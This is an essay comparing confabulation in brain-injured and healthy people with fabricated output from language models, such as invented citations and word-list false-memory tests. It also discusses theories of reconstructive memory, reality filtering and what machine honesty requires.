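# Confabulation in humans and language models, and what it means for machine honesty

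## What confabulation, recall and reconstruction are

Confabulation is a false account that someone gives without knowing it is false or intending to deceive. Neurologists first described it in patients with memory loss, who may report holidays they never took or insist they still hold a job they left years ago. Researchers later applied the word to split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, and to healthy people who sincerely give wrong reasons for their own choices. Some now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these also produce fluent false statements about the world and themselves. Others think the comparison is misleading.

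### The clinical idea

Moscovitch, in *Confabulation*, describes confabulation as "honest lying" and gives the example of HW, a 61-year-old man with widespread frontal lobe damage after a brain haemorrhage. HW told an interviewer that he had been married for about four months. He also said, correctly, that he had four children, and gave nearly correct ages for two of them, 32 and 22. When the interviewer asked how he had managed this in four months, HW laughed and said that he and his wife had adopted them. His medical record showed a marriage of more than thirty years, but that did not sound more reasonable to him. Moscovitch calls the four-month marriage a primary confabulation, an honest answer to a question, and the adoption a secondary one, which HW produced to reconcile the short marriage with having four children. HW agreed that his story was a little strange but still believed it.

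That belief separates him from a liar, who says one thing and believes another. Confabulation is harder to distinguish from guessing. A person who guesses can normally admit it, whereas HW said yes when the interviewer asked whether he really believed in the four months. But clinicians have long suspected that some patients invent answers to fill gaps in memory. In *Forms of confabulation*, Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012) tested this by asking 29 amnesic patients about things that do not exist ("Who is Princess Lolita?"), for which nobody can have a stored answer. Patients who answered such questions more readily also tended to give more false answers to ordinary ones. Earlier experiments had found that patients who act on their false memories were not unusually ready to answer such questions, so gap-filling may account for some confabulation but hardly all of it.

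A delusion usually has a single theme and the patient defends it fiercely, whereas confabulations cover many topics and patients often drop them with indifference once corrected. The distinction is not always clear, since some patients have both. In medicine, hallucination means seeing or hearing something that is not there, while confabulation means giving a false account.

HW made his false statements in answer to questions, which clinicians call provoked confabulation. Spontaneous confabulation occurs without a question, and patients may act on it. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist, hospitalized after a burst aneurysm, who was convinced that she worked at the clinic and repeatedly left her therapy sessions to see patients. There are rival theories of why brain damage causes confabulation, several of which attribute it to a failure to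 check memories before voicing them.

"Confabulation" comes from the Latin *confabulari*, to chat. In 1889 the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described a syndrome of severe memory loss common among heavy drinkers. He wrote that a few of his patients had "pseudo-reminiscences", in which they invented a story and kept repeating it. German-speaking psychiatrists replaced his term with "confabulation" in the following years, and Nahum and colleagues credit Carl Wernicke with defining it, in 1900, as memories of events that never happened. Karl Bonhoeffer soon distinguished confabulations of embarrassment, which cover a gap in memory, from fantastic ones. Michael Kopelman introduced the distinction between provoked and spontaneous confabulation in 1987, and in 2008 Schnider proposed four forms, ranging from stray wrong words in a memory test to tales of spy missions. The term also spread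 beyond memory, to blind patients who insist that they can see, and later to healthy people. According to *Stranger than Fiction*, researchers define confabulation in healthy people by the epistemic features of a claim, roughly how it relates to evidence and knowledge, but they disagree about which features all cases share. People extend this wider notion, which doesn't require a brain injury, to machines.

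### How a language model produces an answer

AI researchers usually call a model's plausible but false or unsupported statement a hallucination, though it involves nothing like seeing or hearing. "Confabulation" is also an imperfect term. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an account of research by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, uses "confabulate" to mean generating a plausible but untrue response, which leaves out the clinical conditions about intent and awareness. "Fabrication" is the neutral word because it describes the output without implying anything about a model's intent or awareness.

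A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it by running a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, over an enormous body of text, rather than by writing facts into it. A large model has many billions of weights. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Formally, it lowers the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave that token. Further training shapes how the model converses, including how often it declines to answer.

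When a user types a question, the program splits the prompt into tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer the weights combine the numbers at one position with those at earlier positions. The intermediate results are the activations. From the last layer comes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

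$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how strongly sampling favours the top-scoring tokens. The program samples one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token. Lowering the temperature until the program always takes the top token removes the randomness, but the model can still fabricate because the top token may begin a false statement. The model produces a distribution over next tokens for every prompt, including prompts on which the training text held nothing useful. Anthropic explains that models are always supposed to guess the next word. A model can answer "I don't know", but only if the program picks those tokens over the alternatives.

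An answer can therefore draw on the context, meaning the text in front of the model, or on the weights. Text in the context stays there word for word, and the model can copy from it. The weights work differently. Each batch of training text changes the same shared numbers, so that the finished weights are the starting weights plus the sum of all the changes:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_n$$

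A model's weights are the sum of many training updates, and the individual updates can't be recovered from the total, just as you can't tell from the number 12 whether someone added 7 and 5 or 9 and 3. The weights have no separate record of which document a fact came from, or whether that document was a journal article or a novel. A model can learn that a certain finding appeared in a certain journal, but that is also a pattern learned from the training text, stored in the same weights as the finding and just as liable to error.

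A model may still hold some information about how solid its answer is. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found patterns in the activations that track whether a model recognizes a name as one it can recall facts about. But recognizing a name doesn't mean the model knows where a particular statement about it came from.

Recall is producing content because training stored that particular content or because it is in the context. Reconstruction is composing content from general patterns and partial traces.

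### A famous paper and an obscure one

Suppose a user asks a model, with web search off, for the authors and full references of two papers. One is the Swin Transformer paper, a famous 2021 work on image recognition. The other is a little-known paper on RFM analysis, a marketing technique that sorts customers by how recently they bought, how often they buy and how much they spend. For the famous paper, the model correctly gives the eight authors, beginning with Z. Liu, and the title, conference and page numbers. For the obscure one, it cites a paper that does not exist, with four authors beginning with P. Chitturi, the year 2010, the title "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", and a marketing journal with volume, issue and page numbers.

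Both references are real output from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, obtained them by asking for papers on a topic rather than asking who wrote a particular paper, but the contrast is the same. Niimi could trace parts of the invented reference. Two of the author names seem to come from one genuine study, the opening of the title from another, and the journal name from a third. The rest of the title and the numbers match nothing.

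In the main experiment, Niimi asked a model for 100 references across twenty topics in computer science and checked each by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 pointed to a real paper but got details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper, even though the model had been told to leave blank any field it was unsure about. Accuracy rose with the paper's citation count, and above about 1,200 citations the references were nearly verbatim. Niimi used citation counts to estimate how often a reference occurs in the training text, which is a reasonable but indirect measure, and 100 references from one model is a small sample.

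Larger tests support the basic finding. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models and found that between 11.4% and 56.8% were invented, depending on the model. These rates are a little high, since a web search for 75 of the references classed as invented found that 8 were real. Every model did worse when asked for "recent" work than for "seminal" work, which fits the idea that models recall what the training text repeats. Newer models still have the problem. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), five models released in 2026, again without web search, fabricated 35.3% of their responses and got every field right in 31.8%.

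Users can have trouble telling an invented reference from a real one because the two look alike. The layout of a reference recurs throughout the training text, so a model reproduces it correctly even when the details are invented. Some differences remain, and a simple classifier that Naser trained to separate invented references from real ones by wording and format alone scored 0.876, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People without such a tool miss many invented references. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated 146,932 invented ones for 2025 alone.

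### How an answer was made, and whether it is right

Recall and reconstruction are ways of producing an answer, and either can give a true or a false one. In the example, it is natural to say that the model remembered the Swin Transformer reference and made up the marketing one. Because the first is true and the second is false, "made up" is easily read as "false", but here it describes how the model produced the reference.

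A reconstruction can be true. Anthropic's researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and traced the activations that led to its answer, "Austin". The model first activated a representation of Texas, then combined it with the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one of California, the output changed to "Sacramento". The model presumably recalled the individual facts, but it put the correct answer together from them rather than simply reproducing a stored one.

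A recalled statement can also be false. If an error appears often enough in the training text, a model that reproduces the text faithfully will reproduce the error too. Published papers now contain many invented references, so a model could in principle memorize one. The biomedical study found this to be rare. When models fabricated a reference, they generally produced a new one rather than repeating one already in circulation. False references therefore seem to come mostly from reconstruction, at least for now.

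Philosophers of memory have made the same point about human patients. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* challenges the standard definition of confabulation as false memory, because a confabulation may be accurate. If the faulty process that led HW to say he had been married for four months had happened to give him the right length, the standard definition would not count his answer as a confabulation, even though the process would have been just as faulty. The standard definition does suit clinical practice, because a doctor can check an account against the facts far more easily than inspect the process behind it. Moscovitch observes that many confabulations are coherent and quite ordinary, and are discovered only when someone asks the patient's family or compares the account with what the patient said on another day.

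A single answer can also mix recall and reconstruction, with no change in tone between them. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 got titles and first authors right for papers with relatively few citations, but got journals and page numbers right only for papers with far more. One of the references names a real paper and its real first author, then lists invented co-authors. The biomedical study found the same pattern of a real first author followed by invented co-authors. The two studies differed on dates. Niimi's model had barely learned publication years, while the biomedical references that pointed to real papers mostly had the year right.

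A reader usually cannot tell from one answer whether a model recalled, reconstructed or confabulated it. Asking again helps somewhat. In *GhostCite* (2026), real references recurred across repeated requests much more often than invented ones, and the references that recurred most were famous papers. Recurrence therefore suggests recall, but it is only indirect evidence of truth, because a model would repeat a memorized error just as reliably.

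HW and the model in the example both produced a fluent false account with no outward sign that it was false. HW also believed what he said, so he meets the rest of the definition. People dispute whether a model believes, intends or is aware of anything, so the first question is whether confabulation is one phenomenon in people and models or two that look alike from outside. The second is whether a system can be honest when it presents what it recalls and what it reconstructs in the same way, and perhaps cannot tell them apart. The answer depends on what honesty requires and on whether anything inside the model marked the marketing reference as invented while the model was writing it.

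## The view that all remembering is reconstruction

HW's four-month marriage and GPT-4.1's nonexistent marketing paper look alike from outside, and one explanation is that both came from a fairly ordinary process. On this view, everyone, with or without a brain injury, remembers by putting together an account from partial traces and general knowledge rather than by playing back a record. The result is usually close enough that no one notices. The same process produces confabulations in people and fabrications in models when it has too little information.

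The best-known defender of this view is Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, which include language models. Hallucinations "are exactly what people do, we do it all the time", he said in a talk. *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, by his critic Gary Marcus, quotes the talk at length. Hinton gave his reasons in a public lecture in Hobart, which Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) summarizes. An experience changes the strengths of connections in the brain but is not stored as a record. Later learning changes the connections too. To remember the event, the brain has to generate a story from the current connections, so what the person has learned since affects the story. A language model likewise stores only weights and generates sentences from them. Hinton therefore sees no sharp distinction between recalling something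 and making up something plausible.

Beren (2023), in *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate*, made the same comparison and added an explanation based on training. Where a question in the training text calls for a fact, the correct one usually follows, so a model learns to put a fact there whether or not it has learned the right one. Beren's conclusion that models can't say they don't know is too strong, since later training teaches them to decline some questions, but the training text does push them to answer.

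Hinton's claim that models store no sentences also needs qualifying, since GPT-4.1 could reproduce much-cited references almost word for word in Niimi's tests. Regenerating a real reference is different from composing one out of what references usually look like, even though everything a model produces from its weights is reconstruction in the loose sense that it computes every token afresh.

### The human evidence

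The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett called remembering "an imaginative reconstruction" in *Remembering* (1932), where he published the founding experiments for this view. He had English readers read a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", twice and write it out about fifteen minutes later, then again after days, months or, in a few cases, years. In the tale, a young man joins a war party, hears that his companions are ghosts, and dies the next morning as something black comes out of his mouth. The readers found the tale strange, and their versions grew shorter and more ordinary. Canoes became boats, seal hunting became fishing, and the readers left out the ghosts or explained them.

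Bartlett reported examples rather than statistics, though, and he didn't press anyone to be accurate. When Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson stressed accuracy in a 1967 version, nearly half the usual errors disappeared, so some of Bartlett's readers were probably just telling a story. The basic finding held up in 1999, when Erik Bergman and Henry Roediger repeated the experiment under tighter conditions and found that distortions grew over six months.

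Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed in 1974 that a single word can affect what witnesses report. They played films of traffic accidents to 45 students and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted" each other. Estimates averaged just over 40 miles an hour for "smashed" and just under 32 for "contacted". The wording might have changed only the students' guesses and not their memories, so Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment with 150 students. A week after showing the film, they asked whether there had been any broken glass, though there had been none. Sixteen of the 50 students who had earlier read "smashed" reported glass, against seven of the 50 who had read "hit" and six of the 50 who had not been asked about speed. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports a similar effect,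 in which misleading AI-generated summaries of a video cut eyewitness accuracy from 84% to 45%.

Psychologists still disagree about what such experiments change. In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza gave misled participants a choice between the object they had seen and one that nobody had mentioned. They picked the object they had seen about as often as participants who had not been misled. Apparently, the original memory can survive even when the report is wrong. That is a problem for the idea that later information overwrites the original memory, but less of one for the reconstructive view, which requires only that the report draw on more than the event.

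The clearest demonstration uses word lists. James Deese devised the method in 1959, and Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived it in 1995, so psychologists call it the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task. Participants hear a list such as *bed, rest, tired, dream*, whose words all relate to a missing word, here *sleep*, called the critical lure. In Roediger and McDermott's second experiment, students recalled the lure 55% of the time. On a later recognition test, for lists they had already tried to recall, they accepted 81% of the lures and 79% of the words they had heard. When asked whether they specifically remembered hearing each word or merely knew that it had been there, they claimed to remember 58% of the lures and 57% of the real words.

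Outside the laboratory, a witness's memory can seldom be checked against a recording, but in the Watergate affair it could. John Dean, formerly Richard Nixon's White House counsel, testified to a Senate committee in June 1973, recounting conversations in such detail that reporters called him a human tape recorder. The following month the senators learned that Nixon had been taping his conversations. "John Dean's Memory" (1981), by the psychologist Ulric Neisser, compares the testimony with transcripts of two meetings. Almost nothing in Dean's account of the meeting of 15 September 1972 matched the transcript. Dean testified that Nixon had said his chief of staff, Bob Haldeman, was keeping him posted, and that Dean himself had warned that the matter might some day unravel. Nixon hadn't said that, and Dean had told him nearly the opposite, that nothing would come crashing down. Dean's account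 was much more accurate for the meeting of 21 March 1973, which he had gone into with a prepared speech about a "cancer" on the presidency.

Neisser nevertheless thought Dean was right about what mattered, because there was a cover-up and Nixon was part of it. Hinton uses Dean as his main example and, according to Stellar Moments, says Dean testified to meetings that never happened. The two meetings Neisser checked did happen, but Dean got the words wrong. The example works better with that correction, because it then shows someone sincerely filling in the details of a story whose outline he knew.

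These findings show that people reconstruct when they get things wrong, but errors can't directly establish the broader view that people also reconstruct when they get things right. The word-list studies come closest, because if people remember a word they never heard as vividly as the words they did hear, the feeling of remembering doesn't prove that they are retrieving a record.

### Why memory might work this way

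Daniel Schacter, a Harvard psychologist, and Donna Rose Addis proposed in 2007 that a memory system that sometimes invents things makes sense if memory for events serves the future as well as the past. Suppose you are planning dinner with a new colleague at a restaurant where you have only eaten with your family. To imagine the dinner, you need the colleague from one memory and the restaurant from another. Memory could not easily supply them separately if it stored each event as a fixed recording. It can do so if it stores the elements of events separately and combines them when needed. But such a system can also combine elements that never occurred together, which produces a false memory.

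If they are right, people who cannot remember their past should also have trouble imagining a future. Demis Hassabis and colleagues tested this in 2007 with five patients who had amnesia after damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is needed to remember events. When asked to imagine scenes such as lying on a beach, four of the five gave fragmentary descriptions. But in 2010 Larry Squire's group reported that other patients with hippocampal damage imagined future events as well as healthy people did, so the evidence from patients is mixed.

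The philosopher Kourken Michaelian goes further in *Mental Time Travel* (2016). Most philosophers have held that to remember a party, your present thought must be causally connected to your experience of it. Michaelian drops this condition and defines remembering as imagining an episode from your own past with a system that does this reliably. The same system also imagines future events. On his view, confabulation happens when the system is unreliable. This account is hard to apply to a language model, because the same network is reliable about the Swin Transformer paper and very unreliable about obscure marketing papers. Whether it confabulates then depends on which questions you group together when judging its reliability.

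Sarah Robins, another philosopher, thinks this view treats different errors as the same. Someone who falsely recalls *sleep* does so because they have retained the rest of the list, which Robins calls misremembering. A confabulator's claim need not depend on anything retained from a real event. Her distinction fits Niimi's references rather well. Most of them pointed to a real paper but got details wrong, much as Dean did with a real meeting, while others were wholly invented.

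Schacter's argument has a counterpart for models. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, point to a theory that human memory works by predicting what information a person will need next, which is close to predicting the next token. A model that could only return stored strings would be useless on a new prompt. The ability to combine parts let Claude get from Dallas to Austin, and it plausibly also produced the marketing reference.

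### Word lists for language models

If models remember as people do, they should make the same errors on the word lists. Two groups tested this in 2025. de Langis, Park and colleagues, in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, put twelve lists into the first message of a conversation and then asked, in 168 further messages, whether a given word had been on any of them. They tested six openly available models from 2024, with thirty variations in wording and format. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 eight lists and a similar quiz. The table's figures for people come from Roediger and McDermott, those for GPT-4.1 from Cao and colleagues, and the rest from de Langis and colleagues. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.

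| | Errors on unrelated new words | Errors on lures | Studied words recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11% | 81% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.3% | 11.4% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 20.2% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 6.8% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 1.1% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 32.8% | 31.7% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |

de Langis and colleagues conclude that larger models are not susceptible in the human way, and the numbers bear them out. Among their smaller models, Gemma 2 9B shows a real lure effect. Qwen2 7B does not, despite its many errors, because it did just as badly on unrelated words. Cao and colleagues read their own result as consistent with human false memory, which is generous. GPT-4.1 accepted lures about six percentage points more often than unrelated words, whereas for people the gap was seventy. With eight lists, that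 comes to about one accepted lure per test. Two small open models in the same study rejected every lure.

Both experiments are weak evidence about Hinton's claim, which concerns what training leaves in the weights. The lists stayed in the context, where the model could consult the words at every question. A person who took the test with the lists on the desk would do well too. The near-perfect scores therefore don't refute the view that models reconstruct what they remember, and a large lure effect would not have confirmed it. A better test would train a model on the lists and then question it without them in the prompt.

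Another of Cao and colleagues' experiments did produce an error that looks like reconstruction, even with the text in view. They gave GPT-4.1 980 made-up pairings of an object with a location, then asked about real pairs and about false pairs that recombined the same objects and locations. Each object or location appeared in between one and twenty pairs. As that number rose from one to twenty, the model's acceptance of real pairs barely changed, from 97.0% to 98.8%, but its acceptance of false pairs rose from 16.9% to 52.5%. People show a smaller increase. In a 1983 experiment by Lynne Reder and Brian Ross, their false acceptances rose from 9% to 22% as the number of pairings went from one to four. The marketing reference also combined parts of real references.

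The researchers also looked at how strongly GPT-4.1 leaned towards each answer. For each question $q$ they computed

$$a(q) = \log \frac{P(\text{old} \mid q)}{P(\text{new} \mid q)},$$

which is positive when the model favours "old", meaning that the pair was on the list. For false pairs the average rose from about −4.7 with one pairing to about zero with twenty. For real pairs it rose from 6.6 to 8.3. So even where the model was accepting half the false pairs, it gave the real ones much higher odds on average, and a stricter threshold would have caught many of the errors. Cao and colleagues are careful about what follows from the likeness to people, since very different memory systems can produce the same pattern of behaviour.

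### Fabrication as storytelling

Bartlett's readers turned a strange tale into one that made sense to them, and HW's adoption story made sense of his marriage. In *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) see the same tendency in models. They define confabulation as a drive to arrange the available information into a self-consistent story, even when that information is insufficient. They think this has value because people use stories to make sense of things and to persuade each other. They also warn that eliminating fabrication could damage a model's ability to write coherently.

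To test the idea, they used three collections of chatbot-style dialogue in which earlier researchers had labelled some replies as hallucinated. A classifier trained on Reddit text to distinguish stories from other writing scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how story-like it was. Hallucinated replies scored higher on average than the others in all three collections, at 0.620 against 0.518 in FaithDial, 0.658 against 0.561 in BEGIN, and 0.655 against 0.638 in HaluEval.

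These results support the claim about people better than the claim about models. People wrote the FaithDial replies, and BEGIN mixes human replies with those of early models such as GPT-2. HaluEval is the only dataset whose hallucinations all come from a modern chatbot, and the difference there is tiny. ChatGPT wrote those false replies because researchers told it to, which is closer to writing fiction than to confabulating. In FaithDial, a reply counts as hallucinated if the supplied source doesn't support it, so a true personal anecdote would count.

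The evidence on coherence is even weaker. Sui and colleagues state that hallucinated replies are more coherent than true ones, but their evidence is indirect. Hallucinated replies were more story-like, and more story-like replies were slightly more coherent according to a second classifier. Story-likeness explained very little of the variation in coherence, with a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of fit that starts at 0) of 0.004. Their broader point, that the capacity to fabricate may be linked to the capacity to write well, could still be right.

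### The missing check

Marcus replies to Hinton that human errors are very different from those of language models. He can make this objection and still accept that people reconstruct their memories. If people and models always reconstruct, then reconstruction produces true answers as well as false ones, so it can't by itself explain why someone gives a false one. On that assumption, the interviewer who questioned HW was also reconstructing whenever he remembered his own life, yet he didn't report an imaginary adoption. Something else must differ between the two men, and many neurologists think it is a check that HW's injury had weakened.

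Healthy people seem to have such a check. They can say they have never heard of Princess Lolita when asked about her. Warning participants how the word lists work reduces false recognition, though it doesn't eliminate it. Even Dean told the senators that his mind was not a tape recorder. Niimi's model, by contrast, invented references when it could have left the fields blank.

A defender of the parallel can answer that human checks are poor as well. Roediger and McDermott's students could not tell the lures from the real words by how well they remembered them. In 2001 Roberto Cabeza and colleagues scanned people's brains during a similar test and found a region near the hippocampus that responded more to words the participants had heard than to lures, even though the participants accepted both. Similarly, GPT-4.1's odds for real and false pairs contained information that could have prevented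 an error but didn't. People and models might then differ only in degree. But this reply is about checking rather than reconstruction, and the case for a shared failure has to be made there. Reconstruction can explain how HW arrived at a four-month marriage, but not why he went on believing in it when his children's ages contradicted it.

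## The view that confabulation is a failure of checking

People who try to remember an ordinary day often think of something wrong first. In 1996 the neuropsychologists Paul Burgess and Tim Shallice asked healthy people to recall everyday events and describe their thoughts as they did so, and the speakers made mistakes that they caught and corrected themselves. On the checking view, HW's claim that he had been married for four months began as the same kind of mistake, but unlike them, he didn't catch it.

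On this view, confabulation requires two faults. One produces a false idea, which a damaged memory probably does more often than a healthy one. The other lets the idea pass as a memory. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2020) describes a theory that extends this scheme to delusions, which involve the same failed check but start from a different kind of false idea. The main reason to believe in a second fault is that many patients with severe amnesia never confabulate and simply say they can't remember, so memory loss alone isn't enough to cause confabulation.

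Clinicians disagree about what the check consists of, and at least one prominent researcher doubts that there is one.

### Why gap-filling is not enough

The oldest explanation of confabulation is that patients fill gaps in their memory, which doesn't involve any checking process. If gap-filling fully explained confabulation, patients would invent answers whenever they had no memory to draw on, even about things nobody remembers.

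The memory researcher Gianfranco Dalla Barba tested the gap-filling account by asking patients a mix of ordinary questions and ones that hardly anybody could answer, such as "What did you do on March 13, 1985?" Confabulating patients tend to answer "I don't know" to the second kind, as healthy people do, even though they confabulate about what they did yesterday. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, argue that this refutes the gap-filling account. Schnider (2003) adds that some confabulators can store new pictures normally, so they have less of a gap to fill.

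Belli and colleagues gave a later version of the interview to two patients with Alzheimer's disease. A.R., a 77-year-old woman, had begun to describe journeys to foreign cities she had never visited, and had an explanation for the missing photographs when doctors questioned her. A.G., a man in his fifties, was certain that his sister was stealing from his house. Both got full marks on the thirty unanswerable questions. But across the whole interview A.R. confabulated on only five questions and A.G. on none, so the interview was a weak test for these two patients.

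Since the Princess Lolita experiment, Schnider has accepted that gap-filling explains some of the false answers patients give in conversation, though it doesn't explain why some patients leave the hospital to keep an appointment. *Confabulations (II)*, a review of the competing models, goes a little too far when it calls gap-filling outdated.

### A filter for what is happening now

One of Schnider's best-known patients, a tax accountant with extensive damage to the front of his brain, left the ward because he believed a taxi was waiting to take him to a meeting with the county's financial director. Another, a woman of 58 in hospital after a burst aneurysm, was convinced that she was at home and had to feed her baby, who was by then over thirty. Such stories can nearly always be traced to something real in the patient's past. Schnider therefore thinks that these patients have lost the ability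 to sense whether a memory concerns the present. He calls this ability orbitofrontal reality filtering, after the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes.

To measure it, he and his colleagues showed people a long series of pictures and asked them to identify the repeats. This first run was a plain memory test, because any picture that looked familiar had to be a repeat. An hour later, people saw the same pictures in a different order and were told to forget the first run and report only repeats within the second. Every picture now looked familiar, so to answer correctly, people had to sense whether they had seen it a few moments ago or only in the earlier run.

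Healthy people and amnesics who didn't confabulate did about as well in the second run as in the first. The patients who acted on their confabulations did much worse. Every one of them showed a larger rise in false "yes" answers than anyone in the other two groups, a lack of overlap that is unusual in tests of brain-damaged patients.

This might have happened because the patients stored the new run so weakly that old memories dominated, or because they failed to suppress the old memories. A second experiment used four runs, with breaks of one, five and thirty minutes between them. If the new run had left only a weak trace, the confabulators should have missed more repeats than the other amnesics, but the two groups missed about equally many. Only the confabulators' false alarms climbed steeply from run to run, which suggests that they failed to suppress old memories. The researchers also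 followed eight confabulating patients over five years. Seven stopped confabulating, and their scores on the second run returned to normal, while the eighth continued to confabulate and to fail the test. No other measure of memory or reasoning followed recovery so closely.

The filter seems to work fast. When healthy people do the task with electrodes on their scalps, the pictures that need suppressing produce a distinctive signal 200 to 300 milliseconds after they appear, while signals linked to recognizing a picture come at about 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider concludes that the brain has already sorted a memory as belonging to the present or not before the person knows what the memory is. That would explain why argument has so little effect on these patients. One man in a hospital in Berne admitted that the view from his window didn't look like Bordeaux, then added, "I am not crazy,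 I know that I am in Bordeaux!"

Schnider thinks the filter developed from a much older ability called extinction, which is learning that something no longer brings the expected result. Monkeys with damage to the same part of the brain keep responding to a signal that no longer brings a reward, and neurons there fire when an expected reward fails to arrive. The psychiatrist who kept leaving her therapy sessions to look for her patients never found any waiting, but she kept going. Schnider's group tested the idea by asking amnesic patients to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. The confabulators learned the rule as well as the others but had more trouble switching when it changed. A drug experiment also fits the idea, because dopamine is involved in signalling rewards. Healthy people gave more false "yes" answers on a hard version of the picture task after taking L-dopa,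 which raises dopamine levels, than after taking a drug that blocks dopamine.

This is good evidence, but only about a fairly narrow group of patients. Schnider himself says that only a small proportion of patients who give false answers in conversation have a faulty filter. Most people with the same kind of brain damage are never confused about reality for long. HW may have mistaken an old memory for the present when he said he had been married only a short time, but that can't explain the adoption, since he apparently made it up on the spot to answer an objection.

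### Searching for a memory and verifying it

Moscovitch's own account explains the adoption better. Some memories come to mind automatically in response to a cue. Others take a deliberate search, in which people work out where to look and test whether what they find makes sense. Moscovitch calls this strategic retrieval and thinks it depends on the frontal lobes. Patients who have lost it have only automatic retrieval, so they accept the first thing that comes to mind.

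He and Asaf Gilboa later divided the check into two stages. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017) summarizes them as an early, unconscious stage that gives a memory its feeling of rightness and a later stage that deliberately verifies it. HW would have failed at both. His account of his marriage felt right to him, and when the children's ages contradicted it, he changed his story about the children instead.

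Strategic retrieval and reality filtering lead to different expectations about impersonal facts. A faulty memory search should produce false claims about history as readily as false claims about the patient's own life, provided the questions are equally hard, whereas a failure to separate the present from the past would not obviously affect what a patient says about Napoleon. In 1997 Moscovitch and Melo asked patients to describe events from their own lives and historical events from before they were born, and the confabulators gave false accounts of both. Schnider would probably answer that these were provoked confabulations, which he regards as a separate disorder. He has some evidence for this, since patients who inserted false words when recalling a list were often not the ones who acted on false beliefs.

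If the early stage fails and the later one survives, patients should be able to learn to catch their own errors. Triviño and colleagues tried to teach them in a trial with twenty confabulating patients. Ten had nine sessions over three weeks. In each session they learned twelve items and recalled them immediately and again after a delay, and the therapist told them which answers were right. They confabulated less and gave more correct answers, and relatives noticed an improvement at home. The other ten spent those three weeks on a waiting list and didn't improve. Triviño and colleagues infer that the fault lies early in retrieval and that deliberate checking was largely intact.

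The treatment may well work, although the groups were small and the researchers assigned some patients by where they lived rather than at random. The inference about how it works is weaker. The sessions aimed to improve attention during learning, search during recall and verification afterwards, so a good result can't show which of these had been at fault. Schnider recommends against constantly correcting such patients, because the mother will more easily accept that her baby has already eaten than that her baby is over thirty. His advice and Triviño's treatment could both be sound, since Triviño's therapists corrected answers about newly learned material, not patients' beliefs about their lives.

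### Habits mistaken for events

Dalla Barba objects to the idea of a check. He argues that the frontal lobes could reject false memories only if they knew which memories were true, and that a part of the brain that knew this would be a little person inside the head. Dalla Barba and La Corte also doubt that anyone could verify a memory such as "Last night I had dinner at the restaurant" in a quarter of a second.

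This objection has some force against theories of deliberate verification that never explain how the verifying works, but less against Schnider's theory. His filter signals only that a memory doesn't fit the present, without comparing the memory with the facts. His candidate for the signal is the firing of neurons when something expected fails to happen. Responding to such a signal doesn't require a little person in the head, just as a monkey doesn't need one to stop pressing a lever when the reward stops.

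Dalla Barba's alternative distinguishes two kinds of awareness. Temporal consciousness is awareness of events as part of one's own past, present or future. Knowing consciousness is awareness of impersonal facts, such as who the president is. A single event leaves a fragile trace in the brain, whereas a habit, repeated hundreds of times, leaves a sturdy one. In a confabulating patient, the fragile traces are missing or inaccessible, so temporal consciousness uses the sturdy ones, and the patient experiences a habit as a particular event. For example, confabulating patients in hospital often say they went to work and had dinner at home when asked what they did the day before.

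In an experiment by his group, people studied some items once and others four times. Confabulators, unlike other amnesics, tended to judge that they had seen the repeated items only once. The theory also explains why most confabulations sound ordinary. When a doctor asked a 67-year-old woman how her illness had started, she said that her sore throat had been so bad she couldn't go to school and that her mother had called the doctor. Only her age made the story implausible. In one of the group's studies, fewer than 5% of confabulations were bizarre.

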